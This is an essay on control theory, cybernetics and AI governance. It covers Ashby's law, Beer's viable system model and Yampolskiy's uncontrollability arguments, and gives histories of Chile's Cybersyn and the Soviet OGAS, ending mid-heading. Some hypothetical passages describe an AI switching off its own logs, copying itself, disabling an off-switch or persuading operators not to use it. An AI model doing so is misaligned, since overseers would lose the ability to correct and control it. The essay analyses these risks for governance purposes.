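# Control-theoretic approaches to governing advanced AI and the risk of centralised control

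## What does it mean to govern by control?

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how to keep a system, such as a room, an aircraft or a chemical plant, near a chosen state by measuring it and correcting it. Cybernetics is a broader field from the 1940s, whose founders looked for principles of regulation common to animals, machines and organisations. Since 2024 a growing number of researchers have applied both to the governance of artificial intelligence, at scales from a filter on one chatbot to worldwide limits on AI development. Critics worry that a system capable of controlling AI companies could end up controlling everyone else as well.

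The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, described the new field as the study of control and communication in machines and animals. He and his colleagues named it after the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the source, through Latin, of the English word "governor". Wiener chose the name partly to honour an 1868 article by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell on governors, devices that hold an engine's speed steady. He considered it the first significant paper on feedback. The mechanical and political senses of "govern" therefore share a root, but this doesn't show that a state can be controlled in the way an engine can.

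### The parts of a feedback loop

As Wiener describes it, feedback uses the difference between what a system should be doing and what it is doing as a new input. His example is a ship's steering engine. If friction holds the tiller back, the gap between wheel and tiller lets in more steam, and the engine pushes harder until the gap closes. The engine therefore performs about the same under any load, but a correction that is too abrupt or too late can make the rudder overshoot.

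*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the parts of a control system with a thermostat in an office that someone wants to keep at 20 °C, give or take 2 °C. That range is the reference value. The thermometer is the sensor, the thermostat's switch is the controller, and the heater is the actuator, the part that acts. The room is the controlled process, and the cold outside is a disturbance.

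Suppose the room loses 0.2 °C an hour for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and the heater at full power adds 6 °C an hour. When it is 0 °C outside, a room at 18 °C loses 3.6 °C an hour. The thermometer reads 18, the controller switches the heater on, and the room begins to warm at a net 2.4 °C an hour. At 22 °C the controller switches the heater off and the room cools again. The thermostat works without any information about how cold it is outside or how leaky the windows are. Feedback is appealing mostly because it corrects for causes that nobody has identified.

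A regulator can work like a thermostat. Suppose AI developers must report serious incidents to a public agency, which can order a developer to suspend a model. Legislators have set a limit of 10 serious incidents a month. One month the agency receives 14 reports, compares that number with the limit, and orders the developer to suspend the model until the fault is repaired. Then the model goes back into use and the count starts again.

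| Part of the loop | Office heating | AI incident regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | The room | The model in use and the firm that runs it |
| Reference value | 18 to 22 °C | At most 10 serious incidents a month |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Incident reports |
| Controller | Thermostat switch | The agency's staff and rules |
| Actuator | Heater | Suspension order |
| Disturbance | Cold weather | A faulty update, a new method of misuse |

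The match is imperfect because a firm that files incident reports, unlike a thermometer, has a stake in what it reports. Chin and colleagues recount that some management theorists add a communications network to the list of parts. In an office that network is a wire, but for the agency it consists of a reporting duty, a set of forms and a person at the firm who decides whether an event was "serious".

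The actuator is also cruder than the table suggests. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference with participants from 11 countries, points out that an AI system is hard to shut down when it runs in many places at once, or when it is in the middle of a critical task, such as driving, that something else must take over first.

### Control without feedback

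Open-loop control acts without measuring the result. A boiler on a timer heats for two hours every morning, however warm or cold the building is. A policy equivalent would be a law that makes every developer wait six months between finishing a model and releasing it, whatever happens in the meantime. Such a rule is simple to run and leaves little room for argument, but it generates no evidence about whether six months was too long or too short.

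Feedforward control acts on a disturbance before it takes effect. A caretaker uses it when she reads a forecast of frost and turns the heating on at midnight. To do this well, she needs a rough model of how much heat the building will lose in a frost. In AI policy, an example would be requiring extra safety tests from any developer who plans to train a model with more than a set amount of compute, the chips and processing power used in training. The regulator has not seen any harm yet and is relying on a theory that more compute brings more dangerous abilities. If the theory is wrong, the rule will require extra tests of harmless models and miss harmful ones.

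The incident regulator uses feedback, so it can act only after something has gone wrong. That may be tolerable for a chatbot that occasionally gives bad tax advice, but for an irreversible harm, feedback on the harm itself comes too late. The regulator then has to use feedforward or measure something earlier, such as near misses or test results.

### Observability and controllability

Whether any such loop can work depends on the system being observable and controllable. A system is observable if someone can infer its state from what the sensors measure, and controllable if the available actions can bring it to the desired state.

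Suppose the agency receives five incident reports in a month. The firm may have had five incidents and reported them all, or had fifty and reported one in ten. The true state is unobservable from the count alone. With a second sensor, such as random audits or a channel for whistleblowers, the agency could tell the two cases apart. How often the agency measures also matters, and Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that takes the temperature once a year.

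Observability does not require seeing everything. Chin and colleagues note that sensing is nearly always partial, and that the goal ought to determine what to measure. This has some political importance, because people can use "we need better data" to argue for collecting more data indefinitely unless somebody ties it to a stated goal.

In the office example, controllability fails if a blizzard lowers the outside temperature to −15 °C. At 18 °C the room now loses 6.6 °C an hour and the heater can supply only 6, so the temperature falls to 15 °C and stays there, even though the thermometer and switch work perfectly. This heater would still pass the textbook test for simple linear systems, which puts no limit on the strength of the inputs. For governance, what matters is the looser version of controllability, which counts only the powers an agency actually holds. A regulator can face the same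 problem as the heater. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, then anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and an order to the developer does not reach the copies.

### Setting goals as well as reaching them

The account so far takes the loop's reference value as given. Chin and colleagues think this leaves out half of what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them, where the result is not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Someone who plans to get rich by winning the lottery isn't in control either, even if they win, because buying tickets is not a reliable way to get rich.

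They derive four requirements for control. The controller must be able to set goals, and to reset them when they fail or stop mattering. It also needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. It must have requisite variety, which means roughly enough different responses to meet the disturbances that arise. Where the work passes through other people or subordinate units, their goals must align sufficiently with those of the whole.

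Their example of alignment is a delivery company. The company sets routes, schedules and bonuses but leaves the driving to its drivers, so it needs drivers who intend to arrive on time. A driver's wish to learn the guitar after work doesn't concern the company, because alignment matters only where the two sets of goals interact. Rules that enforce alignment also limit what a driver can do when a road is closed, so a company that wants reliable deliveries may have to leave many decisions to its drivers.

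Engineers define control as making some output behave in a desired way by manipulating some input. Chin and colleagues accept that this suits a nuclear power station, but it fits less well when a political party controls a country or a teacher controls a class, because they work on people who have goals of their own, largely through constraints and incentives. Chin and colleagues also criticise existing definitions for describing how to get an outcome with little connection to why anyone wants it. A thermostat receives its goal from outside, whereas the people who set a state's goals are often part of the machinery that pursues them. The United States government, for example, set the goal of a moon landing and then formed part of an effort that employed up to 400,000 workers.

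The definition leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. Two people could therefore accept it and still disagree about whether a government is in control of AI, because one demands no serious incidents and the other will accept a few. The definition is more useful for making people specify who is in control, and of what. Chin and colleagues insist that control is relative, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. For example, a government might control AI while its citizens have no control over the government.

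### What the loop steers

Regulators and companies can build a control loop in which the controlled process is the AI model, the organisation that builds it, or the public. To control the model, its developer filters its outputs, logs its actions and keeps an off-switch. To control the organisation, an agency inspects its safety procedures and tracks its chip purchases. To control the public, a company or a state watches what people ask the models, checks who they are, and cuts off those it distrusts.

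Song and colleagues similarly divide research on control into AI systems, the wider AI ecosystem and the infrastructure of society. Their societal category covers making economies and institutions more resilient to disruption, not steering the people in them. But their agenda for monitoring AI systems also covers the people who use them. It includes "user monitoring" to find people who may be misusing a system, and hardware mechanisms that could show who is running what, where and how much. They note that determined users can spread their activity over several accounts, and that a clumsy monitor can obstruct researchers who probe systems for flaws. Still, a log of what a model did is usually also a log of what a person asked it to do, so an agency that set out to control models could end up monitoring the public without ever having decided to.

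Governance by control is much broader than "AI control", the laboratory research programme that develops ways to monitor and restrain a model even if it subverts its safeguards.

What people mean by technology being out of control also depends on which process is to be controlled. Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, contrasts two complaints. The first, which goes back to Wiener, is that a machine can follow its instructions and still produce a result its maker did not want, as when the sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem enchants a broom and cannot stop it. The second is about who designs and controls the technology, who benefits and who is left out. Elkus observes that the apprentice story takes the designer's point of view and that a user might tell a very different one. Solving the designer's problem need not help the user, and a model that does exactly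 what its owner wants could be worse for other people because of its obedience.

### Who holds the loop

Asking who controls a scheme means asking who sets the goal, who sees the data, and who can enforce the result, by suspending a model or by some other means. In the incident scheme, setting the goal included deciding what counts as serious and that ten a month is tolerable.

A legislature might set the limit, an independent bureau might collect and publish the reports, and a court might have to approve each suspension. Or one ministry might do everything. The table of parts would look the same in both cases, so a diagram of a control loop is a poor guide to who holds power. Dividing the powers also doesn't keep them fully separate. An enforcer with no data of its own depends on whoever has it. If only one body sees the reports, it can shift the limit in practice by reclassifying incidents,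 and outsiders would struggle to notice.

In AI governance, centralised control means that one body sets the goals, sees the data and can enforce the result. This differs from authoritarian rule, under which people can neither contest decisions nor remove those who make them. A democracy could centralise control without becoming authoritarian if it gave one safety agency all three powers over AI but still let developers challenge the agency's orders in court and voters dismiss the ministers responsible for it. A junta that divided the oversight of AI among rival ministries, none of which any citizen could challenge, would be authoritarian without centralising control.

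Chin and colleagues touch on the same distinction when they suggest that a society might no longer count as democratic if it held elections too rarely or had no way to remove leaders who threatened its foundations. Elections, courts and a free press make up an outer loop in which the public is the controller and the government is the controlled process. Centralised control over AI can exist inside a working outer loop. But a body with all three powers is well placed to weaken that loop, because it can withhold the data, change the goal and act before anyone outside knows there is something to contest.

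## How can a regulator control something more complex than itself?

An agency that supervises AI might have a few hundred staff and a short list of legal powers, while a single popular model can have millions of users, each asking it for something different. Chin and colleagues list requisite variety among the requirements for control, where variety means the number of states an observer can tell apart. The idea comes from the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who proved in the 1950s that a regulator with too few responses cannot hold outcomes steady against many different disturbances. His proof does not require a regulator to match everything it regulates, though people often cite it as if it did.

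### The law of requisite variety

Ashby treated regulation as a game on a grid, where each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The regulator sees the disturbance before choosing a response. Ashby assumed that no column contains the same outcome twice, so a regulator that always gave the same response would get as many different outcomes as there are disturbances.

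Suppose a chatbot can develop eight kinds of fault, and its operator can respond in two ways, by filtering the outputs or by rolling the model back to an earlier version. The letters A to H stand for eight different results for users.

| Fault | Result of filtering | Result of rolling back | Operator's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | E | Filter, giving A |
| 2 | E | A | Roll back, giving A |
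| 3 | B | F | Filter, giving B |
| 4 | F | B | Roll back, giving B |
| 5 | C | G | Filter, giving C |
| 6 | G | C | Roll back, giving C |
| 7 | D | H | Filter, giving D |
| 8 | H | D | Roll back, giving D |

By choosing well, the operator cuts eight possible outcomes to four, the fewest that any grid of this kind allows. Each letter appears at most once in each of the two columns, so it can be the outcome for at most two of the eight faults. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, the number of outcomes is at least r divided by c.

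The law looks simpler in logarithms. One bit is the variety of a choice between two options, so eight faults have a variety of 3 bits, two responses have 1 bit, and four outcomes have 2. If V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, the regulator and the outcomes, then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

and here 3 − 1 = 2. To get the same result every time, the operator would need eight responses.

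Since the proof is only about how letters fit into a grid, no experiment can refute it and no invention can get around it. For the same reason, it doesn't show what the grid for a real AI system looks like. It also sets a minimum number of outcomes without guaranteeing that the operator can reach that minimum. If the two columns had no letters in common, for example, the operator would be left with eight outcomes whatever it did.

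The floor matters less when several outcomes are acceptable. If users accept A, B, C and D, two responses are enough. Similarly, a thermostat with two settings can manage a room whose air has a vast number of possible states, because the people in the room accept any state in which the temperature is between 18 and 22 °C.

Some disturbances also lead to the same result without any help from the regulator. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page on cybernetics, represents this buffering with an extra term, K, which lowers the minimum variety of outcomes to V(D) − V(R) − K. If the chatbot has no access to anyone's bank account, several faults that might have lost money in different ways all end in a failed payment. If faults merge in pairs like this, K is 1 bit and the operator could reduce the outcomes to two.

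A regulator must also be able to tell the disturbances apart. If the operator has eight responses but its incident form has only one box, marked "serious" or "not serious", it can match only two responses to what it reads, and the floor goes back up to four. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* about AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through long tasks. An agent needs enough distinguishable internal states as well as enough distinguishable actions, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit. A government that gives its AI agency new powers but no better information may gain very little from them.

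Wang and colleagues state Ashby's law in a form that is easy to misuse. They require a regulator to have at least as much variety as its whole environment, whereas Ashby counted only disturbances, many of which may not need separate responses.

The number of disturbances depends on who is counting. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, argues that viewing part of the world as a system means adopting a perspective, with its own simplifications. One engineer may record "wrong answer" where another records forty kinds of wrong answer. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, considers attempts to apply the law to institutions and nations "more art than science", which seems fair. Nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong with an AI model, so the complaint that an agency "lacks requisite variety" is normally a judgement made without any calculation, though it may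 still be a good one.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

A regulator with enough responses still has to choose the right one each time. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that this requires the regulator to model the system.

They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more evenly spread. With two outcomes, the entropy is 1 bit if each occurs half the time and about 0.81 bits if they split 75 to 25. The best regulator by this measure makes the entropy as low as possible.

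In their proof, the states of the system occur with fixed frequencies, the regulator responds to each state (perhaps at random), and each pairing of state and response leads to one outcome. Suppose a regulator has already reached the lowest possible entropy of outcomes, but in some state it sometimes uses a response that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2. Shifting its choices towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy, which is impossible because the entropy is already at its lowest. In any one state, then, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. The regulator can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy, which leaves a rule that assigns a single response to each state.

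Conant and Ashby call that rule a model of the system because it maps each state of the system to a fixed action by the regulator. They concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, but say that all of these are needlessly complex.

The title is much stronger than the theorem. The proof applies only to the simplest of the best possible regulators, and most regulators that people rely on are neither the simplest nor the best. The theorem also defines "model" very loosely. A night guard whose instructions are to cut the power when a red light shows and do nothing when a green one shows would satisfy the definition without knowing what the machine is for. A rule that prescribes the same response in every state would also count, if that response worked. And because entropy measures how constant outcomes are, a regulator that always produced the same disastrous outcome would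 score perfectly.

Conant and Ashby argue that feedback on errors can never bring the entropy to zero, whereas feedforward control in principle can. A cow generates heat when its brain detects that its blood has cooled, but in an icy wind it starts before its blood cools, because its skin senses the cold first. An AI developer's equivalent of the cow's skin might be an alert that a new method of misuse is circulating online, which could arrive days before the first incident report.

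Later work has tried to give the word "model" a richer meaning. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* revisits the 1970 paper with tools from nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics, which studies how systems store and process information. Another approach is to change the regulator's task so that it must condense its observations into a memory before it learns which of many goals it must serve. It then needs to keep every distinction that could matter for any of them. If the range of goals is wide enough, it has to remember how likely each state of the system is, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. But a regulator with one fixed goal, such as keeping serious incidents below ten a month, can meet it while remembering far less.

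### Closing the gap

When a regulator faces more kinds of disturbance than its responses can handle, it can acquire more responses or reduce the disturbances it faces. It can also leave most of the work to other regulators and regulate them.

Suppose an agency oversees 16 developers, each of which can have four kinds of fault, and each of the 64 possible faults needs its own remedy. The faults therefore have 6 bits of variety. The agency can give eight kinds of order, or 3 bits, so it cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below eight. Legislators will accept at most four, which leaves the agency one bit short.

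The regulator could double its repertoire to 16 kinds of order by adding, say, partial suspensions, mandatory repairs and limits on particular uses. This is the most obvious solution, and it tends to produce several sets of rules, enforced by several agencies. Those rules can conflict, as when a privacy law requires a developer to delete its chat logs and a safety law requires it to keep them. Firms then struggle to work out which rule takes precedence, and enough of this uncertainty weakens the rule of law. Changing one rule can also have side effects on the others. Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so extra rules may keep newcomers out of the market.

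Alternatively, the agency could reduce the variety of what it regulates. If it licensed only eight developers, it would face 32 possible faults and could reduce the outcomes to four. It could get the same result by keeping all 16 developers and banning the kinds of model responsible for half of the faults, such as those that can spend money or run code unsupervised. Or it could forbid users to retrain a model or give it standing instructions, if that removed as many faults. Each option would halve the number of possible faults, and so reduce variety by one bit, but the first would deny some developers a licence and the last would restrict what users can do.

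Simplification makes the rules clearer and cheaper for the agency to enforce. But it also leaves people less room to use their own judgement, reduces creativity and innovation, and may eliminate useful technology along with dangerous technology. An understaffed agency may also find it easier to refuse a licence than to train an inspector. A purely technical argument about variety can therefore lead to fewer firms and fewer freedoms, even if nobody argued for those outcomes.

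However, cutting the number of developers works only if their faults differ. If all 16 have the same four faults and the same four remedies would fix them, the agency faces four disturbances and already has more orders than it needs, so closing half the industry would not help it. Anyone who cites Ashby to argue for having only a few AI companies should show that the companies differ in ways that call for different remedies.

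The remaining option is meta-regulation, or regulating the regulators. The agency sets general principles, each developer works out how to meet them, and the agency checks how well the developer governs itself. Wang and colleagues describe the equivalent for AI agents, in which a "second-order" regulator reviews an ordinary regulator's past performance and selects a new control rule for it. For example, an agency could review a developer's incident history and order a different testing method, without handling any of the incidents itself.

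Ashby's law still applies to meta-regulation, which leaves most of the responding to people inside the firms. They know their systems better than the agency does, so the agency has to deal only with failures of their oversight. But general principles fit unusual cases poorly and will leave some cases uncovered. The law of war addresses this problem with the Martens clause of 1899, which keeps people under the protection of general principles where no specific rule applies. AI law could have a similar clause, though developers would have trouble predicting what it required of them.

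### Beer's viable system model

The British management theorist Stafford Beer turned this kind of delegation into a design for whole organisations. His viable system model, which he worked out in detail in the 1970s, describes any organisation that can survive in a changing environment in terms of five functions:

- **Operations** is the work the organisation exists to do, in units that largely run themselves.
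- **Coordination** keeps those units from getting in one another's way.
- **Control** divides resources among the units, holds them to account and sends auditors to check what they report.
- **Intelligence** looks outwards and ahead.
- **Policy** settles what the organisation is for and decides when the demands of present operations conflict with those of the future.

In Beer's model, each unit of an organisation has the same five functions as the whole, and the organisation is itself a unit in something larger. The model can therefore describe an AI developer and, one level up, the sector in which a regulator supervises it.

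| Function | Inside one developer | Across the AI sector |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Teams that train models and run products | The developers |
| Coordination | Shared release calendar, common fault codes | Standard incident forms, agreed test methods |
| Control | Operations chief, internal auditors | The agency's supervisors and inspectors |
| Intelligence | Researchers who study new threats and what the next model could do | A public institute that tests new models |
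| Policy | The board | The legislature |

Nesting is Beer's answer to the shortage of variety at the top. A developer might have four product teams, each facing 64 kinds of fault with 16 ways to respond. By Ashby's law, a team can at best reduce its 64 faults to four outcomes. Managers who dealt with every fault themselves would face up to 256 cases. If the teams respond to faults first, the managers may face as few as 16, and the agency should face fewer still. The argument for leaving decisions with the teams resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that useful knowledge is scattered among many people.

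When every level filters information, someone may filter out the one message that matters. Beer therefore added an alarm channel that bypasses the hierarchy, which he called "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Suppose an engineer on the coding product discovers that the model has been switching off its own logs. Her report would normally go through a team leader, a head of product and the operations chief, any of whom might hold it back to protect a launch. The alarm channel would take it to the board that afternoon. A matching sector-level channel would take it to the head of the agency or a committee of legislators, even if the board preferred to keep it quiet.

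Such a channel can carry only brief, infrequent messages. If a developer had 5,000 employees and each raised one alarm a year, the board would receive about 14 a day and would soon appoint somebody to filter them. But if staff have to meet a high threshold before using the channel, some of the warnings it exists for will never reach the board, and the model does not specify how high the threshold should be.

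The model also does not determine who should hold each function. One ministry could take on coordination, control, intelligence and policy for the whole sector without changing the chart, and it could use the audit and alarm channels to watch the developers' staff. Beer intended his units to keep their autonomy, and he had a chance to try the idea on a national economy in Chile's Project Cybersyn. Still, the model is a design without a proof comparable to the one for Ashby's law. For AI, it is mostly useful for exposing gaps, such as when a developer's board hears about threats only from the executives who run the products.

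### Do these theorems make advanced AI uncontrollable?

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, is far more pessimistic. He focuses on what he considers the worst case, a machine much more intelligent than people that keeps improving itself, and concludes that humanity could not benefit from it while staying safely in control. He cites impossibility results from many fields, including cybernetics, as evidence.

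He argues from cybernetics in two ways. The first starts from Conant and Ashby, who showed that an effective regulator must be a model of what it regulates. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligent system, so they cannot control it. The second uses requisite variety. To act safely in a world of almost unlimited possibilities, the machine would need an almost unlimited range of responses. People could not restrict that range without removing the variety that safety requires, so they could not control the machine.

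The argument about models relies more on the title of the 1970 paper than on its proof. The proof does not show that a regulator has to understand or predict the system, or that a regulator without a model must fail. It may well be impossible to build a faithful model of a superintelligent machine, but the theorem does not prove that controlling one would therefore be impossible.

As for requisite variety, a restriction can remove dangerous actions and still leave plenty of useful ones. A delivery driver who keeps to the speed limit can find a way round a closed road. The law also depends on Ashby's assumption that a response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, and many safety measures are designed to break that assumption. A cash machine that pays out at most £300 a day limits the loss from a stolen card however clever the thief is. On Ashby's grid, this is a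 column with almost the same entry in every row. An off-switch that always worked would be the extreme case, because that one response would deal with an unlimited variety of behaviour.

The answer depends on whether an off-switch would always work. A thief who learned how to reset the limit would change the grid, and so would an AI system that could copy itself elsewhere, disable the switch or persuade an operator not to use it. The column would then contain as many different outcomes as the system could produce. If the system's abilities kept growing while the operator's responses stayed the same, Ashby's law would begin to apply fully. Yampolskiy's pessimism about very capable systems could therefore be correct, but that depends on facts about those systems that cannot be derived from the theorems.

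A capable AI system could also add to the regulator's variety, by watching other systems or suggesting responses that people had missed. Yampolskiy would reply that this hands control to the machine. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops dead in the middle of the motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
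- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has decided that exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy argues that each step along this scale trades human control for safety. Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them. By that definition, the passenger keeps control when the car drives to a rest stop, because it has chosen only the means to the passenger's goal, but loses control when the car drives to the gym, because it has chosen the goal itself. Yampolskiy's trade-off is most convincing when the machine also decides what people ought to want.

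Yampolskiy's proof against explicit control is the paradox that an AI system ordered to disobey cannot obey the order without disobeying it. This rules out a machine that carries out every order that can be put into words, but it applies equally to soldiers, and few people would conclude that armies are uncontrollable. He claims to prove that nobody can have complete control and complete safety with 100% certainty, and most engineers would say the same of a bridge. The claim becomes alarming only with his premise that partial safety is worthless when human extinction is possible. That premise is a view about acceptable risk, and he softens it by allowing that if people give up some of a system's capability in return for control, the system could be very beneficial and present only a limited risk.

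Yampolskiy makes another concession when he discusses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It rules out any general test that could tell, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, such as safety. He accepts that developers could in theory avoid the problem by designing one particular system to be safe, instead of testing arbitrary systems. He doubts that they will, because he estimates that only about 1% of researchers work on safety, given that a leading machine learning conference drew about 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, there would be only about a 9% chance that the first general AI came from people who had planned for safety from the start. Workshop attendance is a weak guide to who will build such a system or how carefully. Yampolskiy makes a stronger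 point when he notes that nobody had published a rigorous argument that control is possible either, and the flaws in his own argument do not show that it is.

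## What happened when states tried to govern by feedback?

In the 1960s and 1970s, scientists and officials drew up plans to use cybernetic methods to manage state-owned industry in the Soviet Union and Chile, and population size in China. None involved AI, but their designers had to decide what to measure, who would set the goal and who could act on the results. Anyone who wants to control AI companies must make the same decisions. The plans are also some of the best evidence on whether such schemes centralise power, although the sample is narrow because all three governments were committed to socialist planning.

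### Chile: Project Cybersyn

Chileans elected Salvador Allende president in 1970 on a promise to bring in socialism by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over every major mining firm and 68 of the country's most important industries, and it needed a way to manage them. In *Project Cybersyn*, the historian of technology Eden Medina recounts how Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with the third-highest post in the state development corporation, wrote to Stafford Beer for help. Beer arrived in November 1971 and proposed a system that would begin to support decisions by the following March.

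Chile's national computer centre owned four mainframes but could spare time on only one. Beer therefore designed a network that connected the factories to a single computer in Santiago by telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines or radio links. The state telecommunications company had 400 of these machines in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed. Using them saved foreign currency while the United States was cutting off Chile's credit.

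Engineers visited factories, charted how production flowed through them and looked for bottlenecks. From each chart they chose a few indicators for the factory to report every day, such as deliveries of raw material, output and the number of workers absent. A typist sent the day's figures to Santiago. The government had set the overall goal of raising production fast enough to keep up with rising wages. The engineers set the reference values for each factory, as an acceptable range for each indicator, and relied on what the workers told them about their machines.

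Cyberstride, the software on the mainframe, searched the daily figures for changes that mattered. A surprising figure might be the start of a steady or accelerating trend, a lasting jump to a new level, or a brief anomaly. To tell these apart, the software used Bayesian forecasting, which revises the probability of each explanation as new data arrive.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a cement works normally makes 500 tonnes a day and one day reports 400. If a one-day glitch has a 4% chance of happening on any given day and a lasting fall has a 1% chance of starting, the glitch is four times as likely, and nobody in Santiago needs to act yet. If the works reports 400 again the next day, the probability of a lasting fall rises from 20% to more than 85%, because two separate glitches in a row have a chance of only 0.16%. The software could therefore raise an alert on the second day. The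 government's existing reports used monthly or yearly data and might have taken weeks to show the fall.

The alert went first to the factory and rose to the next level only if the factory had not solved the problem within a set time. There were four levels: the firm, its branch of industry, the sector and industry as a whole. If the cement works had five days to repair a kiln and failed, the alert would go to the managers of its branch, and if they failed too, to the sector. This was the alarm channel from Beer's viable system model with a time limit added. The limit determined how independent a factory was, and the same machines could have worked with a long or a short one. Five days would have let managers deal with most stoppages themselves, whereas five minutes would have sent nearly every stoppage to a minister.

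Beer planned to add to the system an economic simulator called CHECO, on which officials could test long-term policies before adopting them. He also planned an operations room, where officials would study the alerts and send advice or orders back to the factories. The prototype room had seven swivel chairs with buttons in the armrests that controlled the screens on the walls. Beer wanted workers to be able to use the room, so it required no typing.

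The team finished only part of this. By May 1973 about 27% of the nationalised enterprises, which earned half of the sector's revenue, had some connection to the system, but engineers had modelled only about 20 factories. The telex network was the only component the government used regularly.

The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when thousands of truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government extended it beyond industry until it ran the length of the country, over 5,000 kilometres. In the command centre 20 telex machines ran at the same time, and Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the messages to learn which roads were open, where the trucks were and which places were short of fuel. One official later said that the machines had helped to organise supplies with only about 200 trucks. Medina concludes that the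 network helped the government survive. People did the comparing and deciding in this feedback loop, which needed almost none of Beer's software.

Beer and Flores drew opposite lessons from the strike. Beer proposed extending cybernetic regulation from production to distribution and consumption. Flores still thought the system useful, but he saw that it could do nothing about inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices or the threat of violence. A second truck strike in August 1973 supported his view. The network again showed officials which trucks and roads were available, but it could not stop opponents from attacking the vehicles that kept running. By the middle of the month, 20 people had died. The government had accurate information but too little power to act on it. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew Allende, who died that day.

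Cyberfolk, another of Beer's plans, would have extended feedback from factories to citizens. Each home would have a dial that people could turn between "unhappy" and "happy" while a politician spoke on television, and the government would see the combined result. The plan never went into operation. The political economist Milton Mueller, in *Control*, objects that it never explained how a turn of the dial would affect a law or a budget, whether the result would bind officials, or what rules would govern the data. In feedback terms, citizens would have been sensors with no power over the controller. The dial also had very little variety. If one viewer thought a price freeze too strict and her neighbour thought it too weak, both would turn their dials to "unhappy", and the minister would not know whether to loosen or tighten it.

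#### Did Cybersyn centralise power?

Beer told an audience in February 1973 that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power". Raúl Espejo, the project's operations manager, later argued that its tools could work only in an organisation whose units had autonomy, and that this requirement protected the project against technocracy, or rule by experts. He accepted that a government could use information technology for coercion but said that this would have been a different project. The Chilean opposition, however, called the project a new form of government surveillance.

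Mueller agrees with neither side. He describes an attempt to run the economy from a central hub, which never collected enough data even to monitor the economy. He quotes the conclusion of Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) that real-time processing of most of the economy "remained a pipe dream", and adds that Hayek could have predicted this 30 years earlier.

The record supports Mueller's account of what the team built, but he is less fair to the design. Beer wanted the government to stop collecting exhaustive reports and concentrate on the industries that most needed help, and the timer left ordinary problems for the factories to solve. But he pressed for workers to control the system and model their own factories mainly after the October strike, a year into the project, when engineers had already been choosing the indicators for months. The telex network, the only component in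 regular use, carried information to Santiago and instructions back out. A crisis therefore pushed the system towards central control, whatever its designers intended, and it is hard to see what in the design would have reversed this. Espejo's "different project" could have used the same telex machines. The coup came before anyone could find out whether a finished Cybersyn would have given workers more power or less.

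### The Soviet Union: OGAS

The Soviet plan was older and far larger. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing, proposed a network of computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and solve economic problems in peacetime. Slava Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the military disliked the idea because it did not want civilian work done on military facilities.

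Viktor Glushkov, who became director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev in 1962, took up the idea and proposed a civilian version, the All-State Automated System, or OGAS. He wanted it to carry all the information that planners used to run the economy, such as what each factory produced, needed and owed. The network would have one centre in Moscow, up to 200 in other large cities and as many as 20,000 in factories and enterprises, all connected by telephone lines. Glushkov expected it to take 30 years to complete. The historian Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016), describes a system that would manage communications between hundreds of thousands of workers, managers and administrators in real time.

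Glushkov justified this scale by estimating that managing the Soviet economy had required about 10¹⁴ mathematical operations a year in the 1930s and about 10¹⁶ by the mid-1970s. If one person without a machine can do a million operations a year, the work had grown from a job for 100 million people to one for 10 billion, about 40 times the Soviet population. He concluded that planning could continue only with computers. His argument assumes that somebody has to do all these calculations for the whole economy, which supporters of markets deny.

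Communist Party leaders would continue to set the goals, and OGAS would help officials reach them. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, sees a contradiction in this, because the cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with a tool whose uses the government would define. Glushkov had radical aims of his own. He wanted to replace cash with electronic payments and eventually move the country towards an economy without money. According to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, officials removed this proposal from the first draft as premature and ordered the preparatory papers destroyed.

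Although any terminal could have contacted any other without going through Moscow, the network was designed to make central planning work. Glushkov recalled that a British newspaper had accused him of building it for the KGB, the Soviet secret police, to store information on every citizen. He denied this and blamed the CIA for the campaign. Whether or not the accusation was true, a one-party state could have used a network that recorded every payment to monitor its citizens closely.

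#### The decision of 1970

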